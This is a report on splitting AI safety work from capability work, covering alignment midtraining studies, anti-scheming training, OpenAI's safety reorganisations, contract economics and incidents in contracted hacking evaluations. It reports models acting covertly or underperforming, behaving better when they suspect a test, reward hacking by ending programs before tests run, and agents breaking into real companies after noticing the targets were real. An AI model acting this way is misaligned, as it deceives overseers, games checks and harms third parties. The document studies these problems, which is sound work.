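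They then gave each model questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to chance. The model that had read about misbehaving AI chose it 51% of the time, the one with filtered text 31%, and the one that had read about well-behaved AI 9%. Many of the added documents described situations like those in the questions, but the last model also chose the misaligned action less often on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents (6%, compared with 40% for the ordinary model).

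The effect persisted after a simple form of post-training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents only at the end of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. It also reduced capability less, with the average score on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to 47% rather than to 45%. This is encouraging for a separate contractor, which could start from a finished base model. However, the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment when later training rewarded bad behaviour.

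OpenAI tested the same idea on a stronger model in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs with a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One run used 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AI, another used the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third skipped this stage. All three models then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

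On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests of agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model. They caution that they tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

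This was close to the arrangement a buyer might want, with an outside group preparing the data and a laboratory doing the training. The documents would have been a poor basis for a bonus, because documents about misbehaving AI often worked equally well. A supplier could have met every specification for its documents without improving the finished agent.

Documents may work better when later alignment training builds on them. In model spec midtraining, a form of alignment midtraining, the documents also explain the reasons for the rules, and researchers then fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour. Anthropic reports that adding 41 million tokens of such documents improved results at every amount of fine-tuning it tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The combination substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. The documents and the fine-tuning examples were parts of one design,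 so assigning them to different firms would require close coordination.

In *Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026), university researchers Zhao, Jiang and colleagues took another approach, mixing safety examples with general ones such as mathematics problems. For each of about 185,000 prompts, the base model wrote a structured document covering the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A separate model rejected poor examples, and the base model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

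For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the rate of successful attacks fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and the average score on general tasks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. General scores probably rose in part because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions and many of the new examples were in question-and-answer form, so the comparison after fine-tuning is fairer. The table includes models trained on Geodesic's documents, and "general-only" means the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples.

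| Model and earlier safety work | Attack success after balanced fine-tuning (%) | Attack success after general-only fine-tuning (%) | General score after general-only fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 10.8 | 13.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Geodesic's documents | 7.3 | 14.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, safety mid-training | 5.5 | 7.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 12.6 | 11.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Geodesic's documents | 4.6 | 18.0 | 76.8 |
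| Qwen3-8B, safety mid-training | 3.4 | 5.1 | 78.2 |

The comparison puts Geodesic's documents at some disadvantage, because they concern deception and the pursuit of power, while the tests measured misuse. Still, the effects of safety mid-training lasted well. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on general tasks alone, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model's safety score ended only 1.4 points lower than when they included safety data and rewards. Without safety mid-training, the difference was 13.2 points.

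In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, by contrast, 164 examples undid most of the midtraining. Those examples favoured exactly the behaviour that the charter forbade, whereas general tasks don't reward harmful answers. Together, the results suggest that early safety work can survive later training that ignores safety, but may not survive training that rewards behaviour it was meant to prevent. Scoring code with loopholes rewards such behaviour, so a contractor who works early still depends on how carefully the laboratory builds its training environments.

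Zhao and colleagues also found that the same reasoning examples worked better in midtraining than in ordinary fine-tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, attack success stayed at 22.8% with fine-tuning but fell to 7.5% with midtraining. A firm whose access began at fine-tuning might therefore get no benefit from data that would have worked earlier. When the training data contained only harmful prompts, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused far too many harmless requests. The best balance was about one harmful prompt in four. The other three-quarters of the data was ordinary capability training, so a firm hired to do this job would be doing both alignment and capability work.

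### What outsiders have done with less access

Outsiders can contribute to alignment training without running it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train versions of its o3 and o4-mini models with a specification that forbids such actions. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

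OpenAI kept the weights and ran the training. Apollo worked on the tests and could read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to customers. In that reasoning, the trained models wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. If Apollo had seen only the models' answers, it could have reported the drop in covert actions but would have had trouble noticing that the models' suspicion of being tested may have caused part of it.

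The collaboration is good evidence that a specialist firm can help design and judge alignment training from outside the loop. OpenAI later used part of the same test suite in its midtraining study. The collaboration is much weaker evidence for a fully separate contract, because the laboratory had to agree to the training, carry it out and pay for the computing.

The other way to work without a laboratory's permission is to train one's own model. Geodesic fully controlled its data, training and checkpoints, but before post-training its models were trained on only about 3% as many tokens as the K2 Team's. Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, using donated and public computing. Zhao and colleagues started from open base models and fully controlled everything after that. Such groups can discover methods and publish data, but somebody still has to test whether a method works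 on the buyer's model, and OpenAI's replication suggests that it may not.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research tasks) had repaired ten alignment failures. This supports the view that repair can be a distinct job with its own workers. But the automated researchers were Anthropic's own, so the result doesn't show that a separate company could do the same.

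### What deep access costs

Every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. A model with 375 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 750 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. Secrecy matters less if the developer will publish the weights anyway, as in the European project. But a safety contractor would often want versions that the developer should never publish, including a helpful-only model and checkpoints from before safety training.

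The laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping the contractor inside its own systems, but those systems are becoming harder to enter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it has cut entire computing clusters off from the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access. A contractor working remotely would be an exception to both policies, so deep access might mean sending staff to the laboratory.

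Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a contractor's staff cannot forget what they have read. To prevent reward hacking, a contractor needs the scoring code, environments and data mix, which also reveal how a laboratory makes its model capable. Goyal and colleagues point out that even queries can leak information, since outsiders have used them to copy a model's abilities and extract training data. Developers would worry most about a contractor that also serves their rivals, the same concern that led several laboratories to stop buying data from Scale AI. A public buyer could bar the contractor from working for competitors, but a specialist firm might then have few other customers.

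Deep access can also slow the work down. The K2 Team's post-training took 13.3 days. If a contractor needed a week to examine a checkpoint and return a corrected one, a single wait would lengthen that stage by about half. If the laboratory kept training instead, the correction would apply to an outdated version of the model, and somebody would have to repeat the work on the new one.

Laboratories accept delays for safety when they consider the danger serious enough. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI could decide this alone because it controlled the whole schedule. If two contractors split the work, the contract would have to specify who may stop the run, for how long, and who pays for the idle chips.

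## How safety and capability compete for computing power, staff and time

A laboratory that controls its own training schedule also decides how many chips and people its safety work gets. Safety and capability work are most likely to compete over these resources. A chip running a safety experiment this week can't also train the next product, and a researcher who spends a month looking for deception doesn't spend it improving the model's coding. The company can rent more chips and hire more people, but this takes time, so the competition is strongest over weeks and months.

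The public record of this competition is fullest for OpenAI, because the company has often reorganised its safety teams and former employees have talked about it. The record consists mostly of company statements, staff posts and anonymous accounts, which often disagree.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike led it. They wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years, starting by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to this work over those four years.

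The two kinds of work also appear to compete for the same people. In the announcement, OpenAI calls the alignment of such systems fundamentally a machine learning problem. It moved researchers to the team from elsewhere in the company and invited successful machine learning specialists with no experience of alignment to apply. Many of these people could have worked on capability instead.

OpenAI dissolved the team, which had once had about 25 members, in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike had left, and reassigned those who remained. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20%. The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more chips between budget meetings. It still published some research, including a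 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described testing models during development, with safety and capability in harmony. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions about the chips.

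The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Several thought that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, company politics explains part of the shortage. An internal safety team can lose its resources when it loses a powerful supporter, but a contractor with its own chips would be less exposed to that risk.

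The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still been on schedule. The pledge covered work on the whole problem, to which many teams were expected to contribute, so OpenAI could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

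Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the computing power it promised could have become a small share of its total. If its supply had started at 100 units a year and doubled every year, a fixed 5 units a year would have fallen from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A buyer who wants to reserve computing power for safety should therefore specify the amount, the dates and who may use it. In the European project, the public side supplies the chips, so it could set some aside itself.

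### Safety teams after Superalignment

More safety staff left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, said the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk. The figures are one former employee's estimate, and people who resign in protest have not been moved to capability work.

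Some staff moved voluntarily. The newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. He wrote that he had missed hands-on work. An OpenAI spokesperson expected him to stay involved in preparedness in some way, and said the company had brought all safety governance under one committee.

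In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Gizmodo described the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI had created it instead to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI describing the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand that mission. OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how many engineers or chips went to aligning models.

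In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew from research and alignment to research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change in a memo to staff, which Wired's Maxwell Zeff saw. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. He told Wired that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and should influence important decisions earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

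Chen's reasoning is an argument against hiring a second contractor. If safety and capability teams need a week to agree on changes, that week is about 4% of a six-month development cycle but 17% of a six-week one. Two companies would probably need longer because they would also have to negotiate over access and payment. However, a single leader responsible for both tasks can also move people and chips from one to the other. If OpenAI judged Glaese mainly on capability and release dates, the multitask model predicts that she would favor capability over safety. If it judged her on safety too, she would have a reason to fix problems early.

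In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for having repeated the claim and reported that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

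The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, with senior staff handling separate areas of risk, but differ over whether those staff still form a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, argued that no single team now had an overall view, although nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has that overall view. Neither account establishes how much time these senior staff spend on preparedness, which would be more useful for understanding the competition over staff.

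In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

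Whichever side is right, the dispute matters to a buyer with two contractors, because the safety firm would need the laboratory's employees to explain the lab's systems and point out problems. The former employees warned that their dismissal had made colleagues more cautious. A contract that gave the safety firm access to documents and models could still fail if employees were afraid to talk.

### Other reasons for the changes

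Not all of these changes are evidence that safety is losing resources to capability. In the summer of 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, it lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes to strategy, and cites one source who thought the leaders were underperforming and should have been removed sooner.

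Altman had also asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, which was not a safety project. The competition may therefore have been between the main product and everything else, including some capability work. This would still worry a buyer, because safety research with no immediate use in the main product could lose staff in the same way.

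Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ interpretability researchers, but that does not show whether their alignment staff get more chips, or more reliable access to them, than OpenAI's did.

No laboratory is known to have developed the same model twice, once with a separate safety organisation and once with an integrated one. Comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026 wouldn't isolate the effect of this difference either, because its models, leaders and release schedule changed at about the same time.

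### When poor alignment delays capability work

Events in 2026 also suggest that a laboratory can lose capability by neglecting alignment. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a run that contributed to one of these models, attempts at complex cheating became more common and the training reinforced them. Agents running on that model later carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

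OpenAI responded by quarantining the model's weights, delaying its frontier reinforcement learning runs and speeding up alignment training. It had never meant to release this model, but it could no longer use it for research. It also assigned significantly more computing power to monitoring the models' reasoning. Here too, safety work used chips that could have trained a model. But OpenAI had decided it needed stronger safeguards to continue, so the monitoring also helped make further training possible.

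The two-week pause in August was part of the same tightening of safeguards. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The shelved release is the clearest of these cases, because OpenAI withheld a capable model from customers over its behaviour.

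The August delays are harder to interpret. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the break-in and partly because of what its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would be able to do. A very capable model may need stricter security even if it is well aligned. Some of the delay was therefore due to the model's capability, and better alignment work might not have prevented it.

Poor alignment doesn't always stop a release. Zeff reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July even though the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stop related models either, as OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October. Alignment problems seem to hold back a release only when they are serious enough and somebody has found them.

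### Competing for chips but needed together

Safety and capability work can compete for resources every month even if both are necessary at release. Suppose a training run takes 26 weeks when 80% of the laboratory's chips train the model and 20% do safety work. Moving a quarter of the safety chips to training would shorten the run to about 24.5 weeks, which gives a manager who is behind schedule a reason to move them.

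If the weaker safety work leads to a two-week pause, the laboratory loses more time than it saved. If it instead delays the release by three months, the loss is more than eight times the saving. The value of the faster training depends on the safety work, because the laboratory earns nothing from customers until it releases the model.

On these figures, the threat of a pause may not be enough to protect safety work. If managers care only about average time, cutting the chips used for safety work is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a two-week pause by more than about 76 percentage points, or of a three-month delay by more than about 12 points. Managers may also underestimate the risk, since the saving is certain and visible while the delay is uncertain and months away. The calculation also leaves out harm to others, which a public buyer would want to count. For example, Hugging Face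 had to deal with a break-in that began in OpenAI's evaluations.

The example assumes that any chip can do either job and that safety work doesn't affect training speed. If engineers who remove loopholes from the scoring code also make training more efficient, moving them to other work saves less than 1.5 weeks, or nothing. The two kinds of work would then be complements in cost. The pauses and the shelved release show that the finished model is worth more when both tasks have gone well, which is complementarity in value, but they provide no evidence of complementarity in cost.

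A laboratory that sells its own model loses revenue when it has to shelve a release, so it has some reason to pay for safety work even if nobody requires it. A contractor paid only for benchmark scores has no such reason. If its pay depended on the model's release, it would have a reason to care about safety, but only about problems the release test could detect.

Hiring a second firm for safety work would give that work its own staff and possibly its own chips, which would protect it from the kind of budget decisions that Superalignment's members described. The two firms would still depend on each other at release. The capability firm could be left waiting with idle chips if the safety firm failed, and a badly designed training run could leave the safety firm with more problems than it had the budget to fix.

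OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The company argues that laboratories are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, and that much safety work must be closely integrated with building the model. It considers independent researchers well suited to conceptual and theoretical work in fields such as game theory and cryptography, where it says laboratories often have no advantage.

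This division is convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves the company in control of the work that affects its products. It also fits the evidence on resources, since the fund usually gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, and theoretical work needs few of a laboratory's chips and little of its engineers' time. A public buyer could therefore pay for theoretical research separately without taking much from capability work. The buyer would still need an arrangement for the safety work that shares the laboratory's training runs, where competition for resources is strongest.

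## Contracts that divide the work in part

A buyer can separate some of the safety work from capability work. In a handover contract, a laboratory trains the model for capability, a safety firm trains it for alignment, and the two pass it back and forth. In an examiner contract, one developer does both kinds of work, and an outside firm tests the model but never changes it. In an on-site contract, one developer trains the model while a safety contractor hired by the buyer works on the developer's premises.

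### One fault under three contracts

Suppose a laboratory plans 14 days of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On day 4, the model discovers the trick seen in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, ending a program early so that the tests never run. Its scores rise, and training reinforces the trick. Once somebody notices, engineers need three days to repair the scoring code. They must then restart from the day 4 checkpoint and repeat the remaining ten days of training.

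Under the handover contract, only the laboratory is present when the cheating starts. If its bonus depends on the scores, it has little reason to ask why they are rising. The safety firm receives the model on day 14 and finds the cheating after a week's work. It can train the model to cheat less, but the model would learn to cheat again in the next round of reinforcement learning because the loophole is still in the code. The laboratory repairs the code, repeats ten days of training and hands the model over for another week. The model is ready on day 41 instead of day 21.

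Suppose that under the examiner contract, the outside firm receives a checkpoint every week and needs two days to test it. It would report the cheating on day 9, a delay of 8 days. If it saw only the finished model, the delay would be 15 days. An on-site contractor who reads the scoring logs every day might notice the cheating on day 5, a delay of 4 days.

| | Handover contract | Examiner contract | On-site contract |
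|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice? | The safety firm, after the handover | The examiner, at the next checkpoint | The safety contractor, from the logs |
| Who can change the training? | The laboratory, except during the safety firm's own stage | The developer | The developer, and the contractor if its agreement allows |
| How long is the delay? | 20 days | 8 days, or 15 if the examiner sees only the finished model | 4 days |
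| Who pays for the delay? | Probably the buyer, unless the contract assigns the cost | The developer, under a fixed price | The developer, though it may blame the contractor for part of it |
| Who gets the blame? | Each firm can blame the other | The developer for the fault, and the examiner if it missed it | Both, if both worked on the scoring code |

The delays follow from the invented timetable, and a careful developer might notice the cheating first under any of the contracts. The differences in responsibility depend less on that timetable. Under the handover contract, the laboratory can truthfully say that it met its capability target, and the safety firm can truthfully say that the model was already cheating when it arrived. The buyer could make the laboratory pay for any fault present at the handover, but the laboratory would then be responsible for much of the safety work the buyer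 meant to give to the safety firm.

The on-site contract is the fastest, but it makes the contractor a poor judge of the result. A contractor that helped rewrite the scoring code would be assessing its own work if the buyer asked it whether the repair worked. The developer could also ignore the contractor's warnings unless the contract let the contractor stop the run. A buyer who chose this arrangement would therefore still want an outside examiner.

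### Paying for a safety score

Under any of these contracts, the buyer might want to pay more for a better safety score. Many such scores rise with general capability, so the safety contractor could collect a bonus for gains that came from the laboratory's capability work. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared a set of safety benchmarks with a single capability score and concluded that around half were closely tied to capability or to the amount of computing used in training. The table gives some of their correlations for chat models. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

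| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoidance of social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to human-written attacks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
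| Avoidance of harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoidance of flattery | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Suppose the buyer pays the safety firm €100,000 for each point gained on a truthfulness test. The finished model scores 8 points higher than the original, but 7 of those points came from the laboratory's training. The firm receives €800,000, though its own work earned only €100,000. On a flattery test, the buyer could underpay the firm instead. If the laboratory's training lowers the score by 5 points and the safety firm raises it by 3, the finished model scores 2 points lower than the original, and the firm gets nothing for useful work.

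The choice of formula can also hide the difference between safety and capability. For example, a buyer might want a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For a model that is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*,

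Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term measures the error in confidence, while the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims to be certain gets a better score, 0.10, even though it is overconfident. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while a measure based only on the first term had a 20.1% correlation. A contract should therefore use a measure based only on the first term.

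Testing the model before and after the safety firm's work would avoid most of these errors. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned rules of this kind in later studies, but a buyer can enforce one through the contract. Such tests suit the handover contract, but the comparison is impossible under the on-site contract because both parties may change the training on the same day.

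Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks as training methods change, so a buyer should repeat the calculation with current models before putting a benchmark in a contract. A low correlation would not prove that the benchmark measures safety well.

### Shared blame for the finished model

A buyer who judges only the finished model has a different problem, because each contractor can rely on the other's effort. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this kind of free riding. Suppose two firms' efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ produce a result

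*x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂

and each effort costs its firm half its square. The best plan is for each firm to work 1 unit, which gives a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1.

If nobody can observe the separate efforts, pay can depend only on *x*. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, states the usual condition for a partnership, which is that the members' shares must add up to the whole result:

*s*₁(*x*) + *s*₂(*x*) = *x*

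A firm works the right amount only if it receives the full value of an extra unit of effort, but two firms can't both receive the full value of the same unit. With equal shares, each firm gains only half of the value it adds, so it works 0.5 units, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can keep part of the result. The buyer could pay each firm 0.6 if *x* reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Each firm can then spend 0.5 on effort and keep 0.1, and it would lose its whole payment by doing less work. But the contract can also lead both firms to do nothing, because a firm that expects the other to do nothing would have to spend 2 to reach the target alone.

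The scheme is also harsh when the test is noisy or the firms dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that it does not generally produce the best efforts from risk-averse agents. Rasmusen found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent after a bad result, works in more cases than any other contract that shares out the whole result. A public body would have trouble defending such a contract to the punished firms.

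Tests of finished AI systems are likely to be noisy. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation to the result. In the invented case, if the contract were based only on the finished model, the safety firm could lose its fee over a loophole it had no right to close. The buyer would also save money whenever the model narrowly missed the target, so both firms would want a third party to run the test.

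Holmstrom's paper also finds that extra information is worth collecting if it reveals something about effort. Scoring logs and tests at each handover would qualify, because they would show that the cheating began on day 4, before the safety firm had the model.

### Why the examiner should be separate

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might do better with two partisan investigators than with one neutral investigator. Suppose the buyer keeps testing a model unless the evidence favours releasing or rejecting it. One investigator could look for evidence both for and against release. If it finds both, the evidence cancels out and testing continues, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing.

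A neutral investigator is expensive if its pay can depend only on the decision. If each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, an investigator who makes both searches changes the decision 42% of the time, compared with 30% for one who makes a single search. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the buyer must offer a reward of 8.33 for changing the decision in either direction, and expects to pay 3.50. Two advocates would cost less. Each wins with probability 0.21, when it finds evidence and the other does not, so a reward of 4.76 just covers the cost of its search. The buyer expects to pay 2.00 in total.

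A developer who is paid when the model is released is already an advocate for release, and an outside examiner who looks only for faults would argue the other side. The buyer would still have to give the examiner enough access, because the developer holds most of the evidence and has a reason to keep quiet about anything that might delay the model.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, and also finds partisan agents cheaper than impartial ones. An examiner paid whenever the buyer rejects a model might still exaggerate its faults. In practice, a buyer could pay a bounty for each serious fault that the developer can reproduce. The buyer would have to define "serious", or the examiner could earn more by reporting many trivial faults than one dangerous one.

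NASA separates examination from repair in its software projects. Its Independent Verification and Validation programme checks critical software for selected missions while the project teams are still developing it. The programme has its own management and funding, so a project manager who is behind schedule can't simply cancel the checks. Its analysts report problems, and the project team decides how to correct them. This is a useful precedent for an examiner contract, but an examiner can't read an AI model's goals from its weights the way NASA's analysts can compare readable code with written requirements.

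### Contracted tests that reached real companies

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees, tests how well AI models can hack. The Indian Express article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test. Irregular tells a model to attack a target inside a safe environment, scores the attempt and recommends safeguards to the developer. In 2026, some of these environments were connected to the internet, and models attacked real organisations. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents was a separate incident.

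*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its cases to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the machines open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six runs had compromised three organisations, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

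In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a production database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

OpenAI similarly said that Irregular had accidentally given an OpenAI model internet access, and that the model hacked a website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed in August that Irregular had been involved in an incident with Meta's models. Google had also disclosed one by November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

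Irregular's emphasis changed over time. In August, a spokesperson told Martin that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether other clients had been affected. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the company had made an error and that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. He said that a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls misconfigured, that the models had not subverted any safeguards, and that Irregular had fixed the problem within a day.

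Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 found evidence that the company was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. A better-aligned model might have stopped, so the developer that trained these models bears some of the responsibility.

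These accounts don't make clear who was responsible for checking the isolation before each test. A buyer's contract should assign that responsibility to one named party and require a simple check, such as having the test machine try to reach an outside address before the model starts. It should also require an automatic search of the logs. About one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's review involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

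The incidents also show a risk of relying on one specialist firm. Irregular's experience with several laboratories probably makes it a better tester, but the same mistake affected several of its clients. Irregular's explanation that it was under time pressure also fits the multitask model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

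Anthropic put the promise into practice in October through an agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

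Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier can carry out only narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions.

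The publication rights were hard to negotiate. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed in November.

Funding is a further difficulty. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would seem to fail that test. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would fail that test too. Anthropic acknowledges that standards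 for funding are unsettled, and has discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Such groups are more independent, but they can send only as many people as their donors will fund.

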